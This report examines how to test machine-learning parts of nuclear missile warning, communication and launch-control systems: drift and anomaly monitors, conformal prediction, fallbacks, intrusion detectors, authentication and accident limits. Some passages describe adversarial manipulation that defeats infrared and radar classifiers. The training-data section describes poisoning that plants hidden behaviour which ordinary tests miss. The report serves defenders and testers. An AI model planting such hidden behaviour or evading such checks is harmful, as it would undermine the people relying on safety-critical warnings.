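At half an hour each, the false alerts would take about 219 hours a year to investigate. The effect on attention is probably worse, because someone who has checked hundreds of alerts and found nothing will tend to check the next one less carefully. Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable such monitors.

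Limiting hourly checks to one false alert a year means lowering the chance of a false alert per check to about 1 in 8,760. If the monitored quantity follows a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.7 standard deviations. To keep a 90 per cent chance of detecting the same drift, each check would need nearly three times as many tracks. If tracks arrive at a fixed rate, the monitor must either wait longer to collect them or miss smaller changes.

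*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of a monitor instead of at each check. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that new data will look different from old data. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off when nothing has changed.

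This protection makes the monitor slower. Under the betting rule that Prinster and colleagues use, one observation can multiply the money by at most 1.5, so multiplying it by 100 takes at least 12 observations. Twelve ordinary tracks arrive in little more than an hour, but 12 real launches take over two months. The full method also needs labels, though a simpler version that monitors only the inputs does not.

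### Detecting unfamiliar tracks

An out-of-distribution detector checks each track separately, so it can flag a single unusual missile that a drift test would miss. It measures how far the track's features are from those of the training examples and raises an alert if the distance exceeds a threshold.

*Explainable Online Validation of Machine Learning Models for Practical Applications* (2020) describes a version that compares the new sensor values only with those of earlier examples that received the same answer from the model. A track that the filter called false would raise an alert if it didn't resemble earlier false tracks. The method needs enough examples of each answer, which would be a problem for tracks the filter calls real.

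In missile warning, the software could show operators every track that this kind of detector flags, whatever score the filter gave it. This would protect against some misses and add little work. If the detector flagged 1 per cent of all tracks, operators would see at most 65 extra tracks a month, or about two a day, on top of the 1,300 or so that the filter already passes.

However, the detector can only use the features it receives. If a new missile produced the same speed, altitude and brightness readings as an aircraft, the detector would not flag it as unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily an error. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same principle to find radar targets, which stand out because they differ from the surrounding clutter and noise.

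### Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Engineers can check this by grouping past tracks by score and counting how many in each group were real, and they can raise an alert if calibration worsens. But this check also needs labels, and a calibrated model can become miscalibrated if the base rate changes.

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible labels with a guaranteed error rate, α. Engineers take n labelled tracks that they kept out of training and score how poorly the model's output for each one fits its true label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a limit. For a new track, the software includes every label whose score is no higher than the limit. The set can contain "real", "false", both or neither.

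If X is the new track, Y its true label and C(X) the set, the coverage guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.01, the set includes the true label at least 99 per cent of the time, however poor the model is. This guarantee assumes the calibration tracks and the new track are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all tracks. Real missile tracks are so rare that software could meet the guarantee by labelling every track "false", and miss every missile. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly warns that a model can reach 90 per cent coverage while consistently failing on cases it has not seen.

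Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on real tracks alone. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) takes this approach with unsafe flight conditions, setting the threshold to limit the rate of missed warnings. With N examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without alerting on everything is 1/(N + 1). For 83 real tracks, that is about 1.2 per cent, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 real tracks. The 1.2 per cent figure is a weaker claim than the 3.6 per cent from the rule of three, because it is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. The miss rate with the set they actually have could be higher.

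A new missile or a new war would break exchangeability, and the guarantee can then fail badly. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, had a coverage target of 90 per cent. Coverage ranged from 84 to almost 100 per cent in validation, but from 12 to 100 per cent after the data shifted. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in class proportions was enough to break the guarantee. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the calibration data if they know the new proportions in advance, but a warning centre can't know what mix of missiles the next war will involve.

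### Abstention

A model abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person or another system. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that a model using conformal prediction can abstain when its prediction set is empty or contains too many labels. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate abstention threshold for the sensors of autonomous systems. If the track filter abstained, it would leave the track on the operator's display.

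In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested how well abstention controls errors, using simulated data, recordings of working and faulty machines, and real and AI-generated images. In the simulations, they chose a threshold that kept the error rate on 200 calibration examples within 5 per cent. On new data of the same kind, the error rate among the answers exceeded 5 per cent in 49 to 73 per cent of trials. A threshold that meets an error limit on the data used to choose it may therefore fail to meet it in service.

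Thresholds based on an exact statistical bound always kept error rates within their limits in these simulations, but they needed more evidence. A 5 per cent limit required at least 149 answers without an error. When Zhou and Wang simulated new data from groups missing from the calibration set, error rates exceeded the limit in 9 to 30 per cent of trials, although the method should have allowed this in at most 10 per cent. In the machine recordings, nearly all of these failures came from one type of machine, valves. A new family of missiles could cause similar failures in a warning filter.

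Setting the threshold by the hardest known group mostly brought errors back within the limit, but at a 10 per cent limit the share of cases the model answered fell from 62 to 2 per cent. A track filter that cautious would save operators almost no work. It would also tend to abstain on many cases at once. A mass launch, for example, could produce many unfamiliar tracks together, and the software would pass them all to operators when they had the least time.

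### Falling back to a simpler system

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance, in which a learned model runs beside a less capable but more dependable one and a decision module selects between their outputs in real time. The module may use the more dependable model's output if the system is in a state that was rare in training, if the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, or if a tiny change to the input would change the learned model's output.

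The guidebook says testers should also verify that the module recognises when the learned model is unreliable, that it switches to the fallback and back in time, and that the fallback performs adequately. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider that person's attention, fatigue, bias and response time.

How many real tracks the system misses depends heavily on the fallback, as an invented example shows. Suppose a learned model misses 1 per cent of real tracks. The decision module switches to the fallback for 90 per cent of those, and also for 5 per cent of the tracks that the learned model would have kept. If the fallback misses 2 per cent of whatever it receives, the combined miss rate is about 0.2 per cent. But the tracks that the learned model misses are probably hard for the fallback too. If the fallback misses half of those it receives, and still 2 per cent of the others,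 the combined rate is about 0.65 per cent, which removes more than half of the improvement.

The track filter has an unusually good fallback, which is to show operators every track, as happens now. This can't hide a missile from them, but it raises their load from about two tracks an hour to nine. A fallback for FORGE would be harder to arrange because its developer reports using machine learning at every stage, so someone would have to maintain and regularly test a separate, simpler processing system.

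### Measuring resistance to deception

An adversary trying to make the model fail may choose inputs that none of these monitors would flag. Exchangeability can't be assumed for inputs selected this way, so testers treat deception as a separate condition and measure accuracy under it.

A typical robustness test sets a limit on how much an input may change, looks for harmful changes within that limit, and compares accuracy on the changed and unchanged inputs. This gives an optimistic estimate of robustness, because a better search might find worse changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most defences respond to particular kinds of attack, so an attacker may need only one kind that they don't cover.

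No public test uses missile-warning data, but researchers have recently tested defences on other infrared and radar images. The infrared results below are mean average precision, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The radar results are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test | Defence | Normal images | Manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared street scenes (Zhao and colleagues) | None | 82 | 8–13 |
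| Infrared street scenes (Zhao and colleagues) | Training that uses heat relations | 74 | 67–71 |
| Radar images of vehicles (Brignac and colleagues) | None | 90% | 0–59% |
| Radar images of vehicles (Brignac and colleagues) | Vote over ten generated views | 95% | 86–96% |
| Radar images of vehicles (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | Training on manipulated images | 98% | 76% |
| Radar images of ships (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | Training on manipulated images | 55% | 42% |

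Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, trained detectors on manipulated images and used the fact that some kinds of object usually look warmer than others. The figures in the table are for one detector, YOLO-v8, on 4,200 images. The defended detector was much more resistant to manipulation, but it scored about eight points lower on normal images and also did worse on blurred ones.

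On these figures, the defence raises the average score only if more than about 12 per cent of images are manipulated. Nearly all the tracks in a warning system are ordinary, so by that measure the defence would not be worth using. But an average is probably the wrong measure, because an adversary has most reason to use deception in a real attack. A test report should give separate scores for ordinary and manipulated images and let the people responsible decide how to weigh them.

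*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against manipulated images, using 500 radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. The defence generates views of the same vehicle from other angles, classifies each view and takes a majority vote. The results are impressive, but the manipulations were designed without taking the defence into account. The researchers leave tests against an adversary who knows the defence to future work, so its accuracy against a capable opponent is unknown.

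Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, also studied the effect of shrinking a model to fit limited hardware, such as a small satellite's. Making one network 18 times smaller left its accuracy on normal radar images at about 92 per cent but lowered its accuracy on manipulated ones from 75.4 to 73.1 per cent. The loss was small, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it. Engineers should therefore repeat the robustness test on the exact version they install.

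### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified bound covers every possible change up to a certain size, including changes that no tester has thought of. One common way to obtain it is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of that answer, and p is more than one half, the answer can't change for any alteration smaller than

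R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the size of the change across all features, measured as Euclidean distance. In practice, the software estimates p from a sample and uses a lower bound on it, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Suppose engineers have scaled a track's features so that each typically varies by 1. If σ is 0.1 and p is 0.99, R is about 0.23. A change of that size, spread evenly over 30 features, shifts each by only about 4 per cent of its typical variation.

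Taking more samples does not help much. Even if the classifier gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, R would be only about 3.8σ at 99.9 per cent confidence. The other option is to add more noise, but that hides information the classifier needs. When Brignac and colleagues tried randomised smoothing on their radar images, the largest amount of noise reduced accuracy on normal images to 20 per cent. With the smallest amount, accuracy under the strongest manipulation was zero.

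The calculation can also be slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 samples each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes an image. The calculation would be much faster for a track filter with a few dozen features, but testers would still need to include it in the filter's speed test.

The bound applies only to the form of the data to which the software added noise, as *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows for sound. A certificate for the track filter's list of features would not cover the raw infrared signal. A small change in that signal might make software earlier in the chain join the wrong detections, which could change the calculated speed or altitude by far more than R. The bound also would not cover a physical decoy that produced a very different signal.

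A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that returns the same answer with 75 per cent probability for every input and would receive a certificate for all of them. A manipulated input can also receive a certificate, because the bound only measures how far that input is from one that would get a different answer. For missile warning, a certificate is useful evidence that small sensor errors won't change a classification, but not that the system can resist deception in general.

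### Protecting the training data

An adversary could also corrupt a model's training data. According to Cullen and colleagues, this can lower the model's performance or give it a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The certificates described above do not cover such corruption. Ordinary accuracy tests may also miss a hidden behaviour, because the model can perform normally on every test input that doesn't trigger it.

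Protection therefore has to start before training. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends data cards, which describe where training data came from and how developers processed it. Developers can also restrict who may change the data, keep a record of every change, and have a second team check a sample of the labels against the original sensor recordings. The test data should come by a separate route, so that one corrupted source can't affect both the model and its test.

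Testers can check whether any source of training data has undue influence by retraining the model without each source in turn and comparing the results. A large change on a few tracks would be a reason to examine the omitted source, although that source might simply have held the only examples of a rare missile. Testers need to repeat these checks whenever developers retrain the model on data from service. Access controls can't fully protect the training data, because some of the most valuable examples are recordings of foreign missile tests, and the country that conducts a test decides what the sensors record.

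## Testing communication links that use machine learning

A communication link can deliver a false warning even when all the sensors and models work correctly. This happened in June 1980, when a faulty chip at NORAD changed zeros to 2s in the messages that checked its lines to other command posts. The error checks NORAD then added are still a useful standard for judging what machine learning could add to a link.

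### How line checks became false warnings

The chip was in a multiplexer, a small computer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages. Its first known failure was on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Harold Brown to the President. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it. On 3 June the SAC display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020, while the Pentagon's display showed no attack for the first 12 minutes. Hart and Goldwater report that officers doubted the warning partly because the command posts were seeing different numbers, which didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would produce. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

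Borning (1987) points out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that these messages had none of the standard protections against errors. A message meaning "no missiles" was almost identical to one reporting an attack. In ASCII, a common code for text, 0 is 0110000 and 2 is 0110010, so a single wrong bit turns one into the other. The published accounts don't specify which code NORAD used. NORAD's new format for line checks left out missile numbers, so a wrong digit could no longer look like an attack.

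NORAD also added two standard error checks. A parity check adds one bit to each group of bits so that the number of 1s is always even. A single wrong bit makes the number odd, so the receiver rejects the message, but the check misses two wrong bits in the same group.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is stronger. The sender treats the bits of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial M(x), divides it by a fixed polynomial G(x) of degree r, and sends the remainder R(x) along with the message:

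xʳM(x) = Q(x)G(x) + R(x)

Here Q(x) is the quotient, and the arithmetic uses only 0s and 1s, with 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if it gets a different remainder. If G(x) is well chosen, the check detects every burst of errors up to r bits long and misses about one in 2ʳ completely random garblings. Suppose a line carries one message a second and noise garbles one in a thousand. About one garbled message would get through every two years with r = 16, and about one every 136,000 years with r = 32. Engineers can calculate this rate in advance, which they can't do for a learned model.

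An error check detects only errors introduced after the sender calculates the check. If the multiplexer had calculated the CRC after the chip inserted the 2s, the other command posts would have accepted the false messages as intact. NORAD therefore also needed its new software, which compared each outgoing message with its source data.

As a first repair after 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed a software interrupt to stop the error from recurring. They then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned on 6 June despite the interrupt, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers should have tested the repair by inserting the fault in a separate copy of the system, but NORAD's off-site test facility did not open until that September. Meanwhile, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. According to GAO, NORAD's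 commander in chief also had to release every outgoing warning message.

False events continued even after these changes, according to GAO's September 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, which blamed the earlier alarms on the chip and lax test procedures.

### Measuring whether an order gets through

Links must also carry orders from commanders to crews. The main public source on how the American military tests whether they do is STRATCOM's instruction SI 526-01 of June 2020, *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*. The Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, obtained parts of it through a freedom of information request, but STRATCOM withheld most of it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, quotes and criticises the released parts.

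The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the reliability of their command and control procedures. It defines reliability as the probability that crews receive a valid emergency action message and do everything needed to commit a weapon within a time limit. The limit covers receiving, decoding and authenticating the message and operating the coded lock on the weapon. If feasible, every flight test should begin with an exercise message, so that one test covers the link, the crew and the weapon. Otherwise the services may test each phase separately, for example with simulated launches.

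The Air Force also runs separate tests, called Giant Ball, of the radio link between the Navy's E-6B aircraft and the land-based missiles. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) requires at least two a month at each missile wing. The aircraft sends a radio test to every launch facility (missile silo) and repeats it for any squadron that had a failure. The crew also tries to reach each launch control centre by voice.

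STRATCOM grades each wing on its connectivity over the previous 12 months. A rate of 99 per cent is fully satisfactory (green) and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable (red), with further grades in between.

### How many checks it takes to tell 99 per cent from 96

A link that works 99 per cent of the time fails 1 check in 100, and one that works 96 per cent of the time fails 4. In a small sample, luck can easily hide the difference. If each check fails independently with probability f, the chance of at most c failures in n checks is

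P(at most c failures) = Σₖ C(n, k) fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checks out of n. Suppose the testers want no more than a 5 per cent chance of failing the good link and no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the bad one. The smallest test that achieves this has 261 checks and allows up to five failures. The good link would have about 2.6 failures on average and the bad one about 10.4.

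Each missile wing has 150 launch facilities, so two Giant Ball tests provide 300 checks, which would appear to be enough to tell the best grade from the worst if the checks were independent. But all 150 checks in one test use the same aircraft, crew and transmitter on the same day, so their results are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.1 (an invented figure), a year's 3,600 checks would be equivalent to only about 226 independent ones, by the formula for grouped trials given earlier. A full year of tests would then be slightly too short to tell the two grades apart.

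The grades in between are harder to justify. Distinguishing 97 per cent from 96 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,600 independent checks. A wing's minimum year of tests provides that many only if none of its checks are correlated, so a small change in grade from one year to the next may be due to chance.

An average can also hide a complete failure. A wing would still score 99.3 per cent and get the top grade if one of its silos never received anything. The Air Force's published rules for Giant Ball don't specify whether passing a repeat test cancels the first failure. If it does, and the attempts are independent, a link that works only 90 per cent of the time would score 99 per cent. A useful report would list first attempts separately and identify any silo that failed repeatedly.

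### What the reliability figures leave out

STRATCOM calculates the chance that a weapon arrives at its target by multiplying the probabilities that it survives until launch, works properly, gets through enemy defences and doesn't hit terrain on the way. The calculation leaves out the probability that the crew receives and carries out the launch order. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and a crew that receives and carries out orders 85 per cent of the time. The combined probability is 76.5 per cent, but planners would still use 90 per cent in their calculation.

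His arithmetic is right, but simply adding the missing factor could also mislead planners. If 100 crews each fail independently 15 per cent of the time, about 85 will act on an order, and the number will rarely fall below 75. If a fault in a shared transmitter causes all the failures, there is an 85 per cent chance that all 100 will act and a 15 per cent chance that none will. The average is 85 in both cases. There is a good argument for reporting command reliability separately, as STRATCOM does, as long as planners also see which failures the crews share.

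Hayes also finds nothing in the instruction that connects the radio grades to the reliability figure for crews. The released text doesn't specify how much a wing's reliability figure should fall if its connectivity falls from 99 to 96.5 per cent. The services can choose different statistical methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

The radio grades measure whether a link is available. They do not measure latency (the delay before a message arrives), variation in that delay, lost data, or whether a cyberattack has altered the message. The crew figure partly covers latency because it includes a time limit. Hayes also notes that the instruction has no measures for AI, such as rates of false alarms and misses, or performance on deceptive inputs. STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since 2020.

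Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, raised a more basic objection in 1987. According to Hayes, Carter argued that nobody can usefully express wartime connectivity as a single probability. The calculation would need estimates of which command posts survive, how radio waves travel through an atmosphere disturbed by nuclear explosions, how well receivers resist jamming, and what currents an electromagnetic pulse creates. These uncertainties compound, so if each of five links in a chain has between a 50 and 95 per cent chance of working, the whole chain has between a 3 and 77 per cent chance.

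Connectivity also changes during an attack, as aircraft move out of range, batteries run down and operators restore some links. Peacetime tests use the normal configuration, but operators in a war would have to improvise. Borning also noted that year that, as far as the public knew, neither superpower had tested its command system with both sides on high alert.

The existing measures can still help "identify deficiencies and/or trends", which is why the instruction requires the crew figure. A radio that fails on a calm day will probably fail in a war, so a bad grade is strong evidence of a problem. Giant Ball can find such a radio because it uses the real aircraft and silos. The Air Force also runs a separate annual test of how well missile sites withstand an electromagnetic pulse, so peacetime testing does cover some wartime effects. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told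 Congress that he had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force once in 27 months, though he added that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well. A good grade is still only weak evidence that the link would survive an attack.

Carter's argument does not rule out narrower estimates. Testers could report the chance that an order arrives within five minutes when two specific relays are missing, and repeat this for many combinations of missing relays. They would need results in this form to test any software that changes routes during an attack.

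### Intrusion detection and the base rate

Hruby and Miller suggest using AI to detect cyberattacks on NC3 links, monitor the health of the network and choose the best path for a message. They recommend trying these uses in less dangerous military systems first. Of these uses, intrusion detection has the most public test results, but those results come from ordinary computer networks.

An intrusion detector examines records of network activity and raises an alarm when one looks like an attack. Older systems compare the activity with a list of known attacks. Systems that use machine learning either train on labelled examples or model normal traffic and flag departures from it, which gives them some chance of catching a new attack.

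Intrusions are very rare compared with harmless traffic. In 2000, Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can do. His example, reproduced in UBC lecture slides (2012), has a million records and one or two intrusions a day, with ten records per intrusion. The table assumes two intrusions a day and a detector that catches all their records.

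| Harmless records that raise an alarm | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 67% |

Recent work sometimes overlooks this. *From Detection to Response* (2026) says it is critical for preventing alert fatigue to catch more than 95 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. In Axelsson's example, a 5 per cent rate would give the staff more than one false alarm every two seconds. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists the base rate among the main weaknesses of such systems. Software can reduce the workload by grouping related alarms into one incident, but a test then has to count false incidents too.

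A nuclear command network should have fewer intrusions than an office network, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its alerts. Traffic should also be more regular, with known senders and few message formats. This suits fixed rules, such as rejecting any message that isn't in a permitted format or doesn't come from a permitted sender. Engineers should measure what a learned detector catches beyond such rules, because most of the attacks it detects may be ones the rules would have stopped anyway.

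### Why detectors do worse on new attacks

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) examines why published detectors often score above 99 per cent although real intrusions remain common. Detectors are usually tested on summaries of network connections, called flows. A single attack can create thousands of similar flows, so a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The same would happen with missile tracks from one long-burning fire.

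Campos first randomly split CIC-IDS2017, a popular public dataset, into training and test sets. The best detectors had an F1 score of at least 0.997. This score combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of attack flows detected), and its maximum is 1. He then held out whole attacks, so that the training data contained no flows from the attack used for testing. The best F1 score fell to 0.596, with a recall of 47 per cent. He had to separate some attacks by day or attack tool, and he also changed the model settings, so leakage between the training and test sets may not explain the whole drop.

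Errors in the dataset also affected the results. Other researchers had corrected mistakes in the labels and in how software had divided the traffic into flows, and the best score with held-out attacks on this corrected version was 0.949. Testers who saw only the first result might have blamed the model for faults in the data.

The detectors also transferred poorly between networks. Campos trained three on the 2017 data and tested them on a similar dataset from 2018, made with largely the same attack tools. The best found 68 per cent of attack flows and the worst 24 per cent. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports accuracies of 95 and 99.8 per cent within two other datasets, but a sharp drop when models were trained on one and tested on the other. *From Detection to Response* cites scores of 99.84 and 95.30 per cent on two datasets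 as evidence of strong generalisation, but its developers adjusted the training for each, so the scores don't show how it would perform on an unfamiliar network.

In Campos's tests, a detector often recognised cross-site scripting, an attack that hides malicious code in web content, even though the flow data did not include that content. He suspects the model had learned some quirk of how the dataset's creators simulated the attack. A detector trained on simulated attacks against a military network could have the same flaw, so testers should use attacks that a separate team created with different tools.

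Precision figures from these datasets don't carry over to real networks either. About a fifth of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are attacks. The best detector tested on held-out attacks had a precision of 80 per cent, which implies that it flagged about 3 per cent of harmless flows. At that rate, the traffic in Axelsson's example would produce about 29,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1 alarm in 3,000 would be genuine.

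These results complicate Hruby and Miller's advice to start with lower-risk systems. Trials on those systems can reveal design faults, but the measured error rates probably won't hold on a nuclear network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) notes that even among civilian networks, industrial traffic differs from office traffic in its devices, protocols and volume. A nuclear network would need its own shadow trial on live traffic, with simulated intrusions inserted into a copy of that traffic.

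### Faults and interference

A learned fault detector uses signs such as rising error counts, weaker signals or odd message timing to identify faults. Engineers can test it by inserting known faults at each point in a copy of the link. One test should recreate the 1980 fault, in which every line was working but the contents of the messages were wrong. A detector that monitored only signal strength and timing would have missed it.

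The test also has to include genuine emergency messages. Like a mass attack in sensor data, a real warning or launch order is so unusual that a model trained on data from ordinary days may flag it as a fault. This causes confusion during an emergency if the software can only raise an alarm, and could stop the order if the software can block messages. Exercise messages can reveal this problem, unless the developers have trained the model to recognise something that appears only in exercises.

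In interference recognition, a receiver measures how the power of a radio signal varies with time and frequency, and a classifier decides whether a disturbance looks like natural noise, a faulty transmitter, another user or deliberate jamming. The result affects what operators do next, such as repairing a faulty transmitter or switching from a jammed channel to an alternative.

Testers mix recorded signals with known types of interference at different strengths and count the errors for each combination. An overall average would depend on the mix of signals in the test, just as it depends on the mix of missile types, and in a crisis most of the signals that matter could be weak. Testers also need to hold out all recordings from some transmitters and locations, for the same reason that Campos held out whole attacks.

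The last nuclear test in the atmosphere was in 1980, so there are no recordings of modern radio links working through the effects of a nuclear explosion. Tests of those conditions depend on simulation, and a machine learning model that scores well in them could still fail in a real explosion if the simulation gets the atmospheric effects wrong.

Mistaking a fault for jamming could be dangerous. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that American and Russian doctrine allowed for a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. A false report of jamming on a nuclear link might therefore look like the start of an attack. Testers should report faults misclassified as jamming separately from other errors, and the classifier should be able to output "unknown".

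### Choosing a route

A conventional network sends messages along routes engineers chose in advance, or follows a fixed rule such as using the shortest working path. Adaptive routing changes the path as conditions change. A machine-learning version would use measurements of delay, errors and lost relays to predict which path is most likely to deliver a message. Hruby and Miller suggest it could also set up new routes during a crisis.

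The current practice of sending a launch order by several routes is hard to improve on. If three routes each deliver it 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least one will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. A model that chose only one of them could never do better than the best single route. A sensible design would keep all the fixed routes and use the model to find additional ones, or to manage less urgent traffic so that orders have enough capacity.

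A network with 20 relays can lose one, two or three of them in 1,350 ways. Testers can simulate every case with both the learned router and a simple fixed rule, and record how often an order arrives before its deadline. The worst cases matter more than the average delay, because an attacker would choose which relays to destroy. Testers also have to vary when relays fail, since losing a relay halfway through a message is different from losing it beforehand.

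Several learned routers can fail together even if each works well alone. If they all detect the same good path, they may all send traffic there, overload it and then move away. A test of a single router would miss this. On the one-way submarine broadcast, a router that learns from acknowledgements would get none and might wrongly treat this as failed delivery.

The Air Force already changes the message-processing software in its launch control centres about every six months, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, and tests whether each change has disrupted other functions. The testers' final report is due within 14 days of the end of the test. If a learned router were updated on that schedule, testers would have to rerun all the simulated failures each time. A computer could do this, but people would have little time to investigate the results.

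### Why authentication relies on cryptography

A CRC can reveal accidental damage but not a forgery, because anyone can calculate the correct remainder for a false message. Authentication requires something that a forger doesn't have. The details for emergency action messages are secret, but a common method in public systems is a message authentication code. The sender combines the message with a secret key to produce a short tag, and the receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. Someone without the key has to guess. If the tag has b bits and the method is sound, each guess succeeds with probability

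P(forgery) = 1/2ᵇ

With 64 bits, that is about 1 in 18 billion billion. This holds only if the key stays secret and nobody finds a weakness in the method. To find such weaknesses, cryptographers publish their methods and invite others to attack them.

A learned model can't provide the same protection. It might wrongly accept only one in a million random forgeries, but a forger could study genuine messages and look for a false one that resembled them. The error rate on a test set doesn't limit how often that would work. A model also accepts or rejects messages according to how typical they look, but a valid launch order must be accepted however unusual it is.

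A valid cryptographic tag shows that someone with the key approved the message, not that the message is true. Neither a CRC nor a cryptographic tag would have stopped the false warnings of 1980 if it was added after NORAD's chip had changed the numbers. An old message can also carry a valid tag, so the receiver needs a time or a serial number to reject repeats. Tests should include damaged, repeated and out-of-date messages as well as forgeries.

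Machine learning could safely help before the cryptographic check, by reconstructing a message from a noisy signal. Suppose the software proposes a million possible versions of a damaged message and the receiver checks each against a 64-bit tag. The chance of accepting any wrong version is about 1 in 18 trillion, however bad the model is. The model therefore adds little risk that the receiver will accept a false order, provided that the model has no access to the key and can't bypass the check. Testers can measure how much it helps real orders get through by sending exercise messages through recorded noise and counting how many the receiver recovers with and without the model. They would also need to time the process, because trying a million versions could delay an order that would otherwise have arrived by another route.

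After the check, a learned model could flag a valid message that arrived at a strange time or by an unexpected route, so that operators could investigate the link. The model should not be able to approve a message that fails the check. Letting it reject a message that passes would add another way to lose a genuine order. If it wrongly rejected 1 valid message in 1,000, a link that otherwise delivered 99.99 per cent of orders would deliver about 99.89 per cent, losing about 11 times as many.

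## Software in launch controls and the rules it must meet

Launch controls must carry out an order once a crew has authenticated the emergency action message, and must do nothing at any other time. Two officers sit in each underground launch control centre for the Minuteman III missiles, which make up the American land-based force. The centre's software checks the state of the missiles, handles their targeting data and sends the commands that enable and launch them. No public source describes a learned model in this software, but the Air Force publishes the software's safety rules, so it is possible to work out which ones a neural network could meet.

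### Critical functions and their limits

The Air Force calls a function critical if it readies a nuclear weapon for use, and it limits how often each one may happen by accident in normal conditions. The figures below come from DAFMAN 91-118 (Department of the Air Force, 2023), an updated manual on whole weapon systems.

| Critical function | What it does | Highest permitted chance of an accident |
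|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Unlocks the weapon for use, as the enable device does in Minuteman | No separate figure |
| Prearming | Gives the first, reversible consent | 1 in a million per aircraft or missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Launch | Ignites the rocket engines | 1 in 10 million per missile for accidental ignition; 1 in a trillion for a full launch sequence |
| Release | Separates a bomb or missile from an aircraft | 1 in a million per weapon position if locked; 1 in 1,000 per unlocking |
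| Arming | Readies the weapon to detonate | 1 in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |
| Navigation validation | Confirms that the weapon is heading for an authorised target | 1 in 1,000 per missile |

These limits cover faults and failures. The Air Force has separate numerical standards for deliberate unauthorised launches, but designers have to ask its Safety Center for them.

No test could confirm the limit of one in a trillion, because by the rule of three it would take three trillion missile lifetimes without an accidental launch. Designers have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate barriers. For example, four independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 lifetimes would meet the limit. But if a single shared fault had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating all four, the overall risk would be about a million times the limit. A learned component that influenced several barriers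 could introduce such a fault, and nobody could measure its failure rate precisely enough to rule this out.

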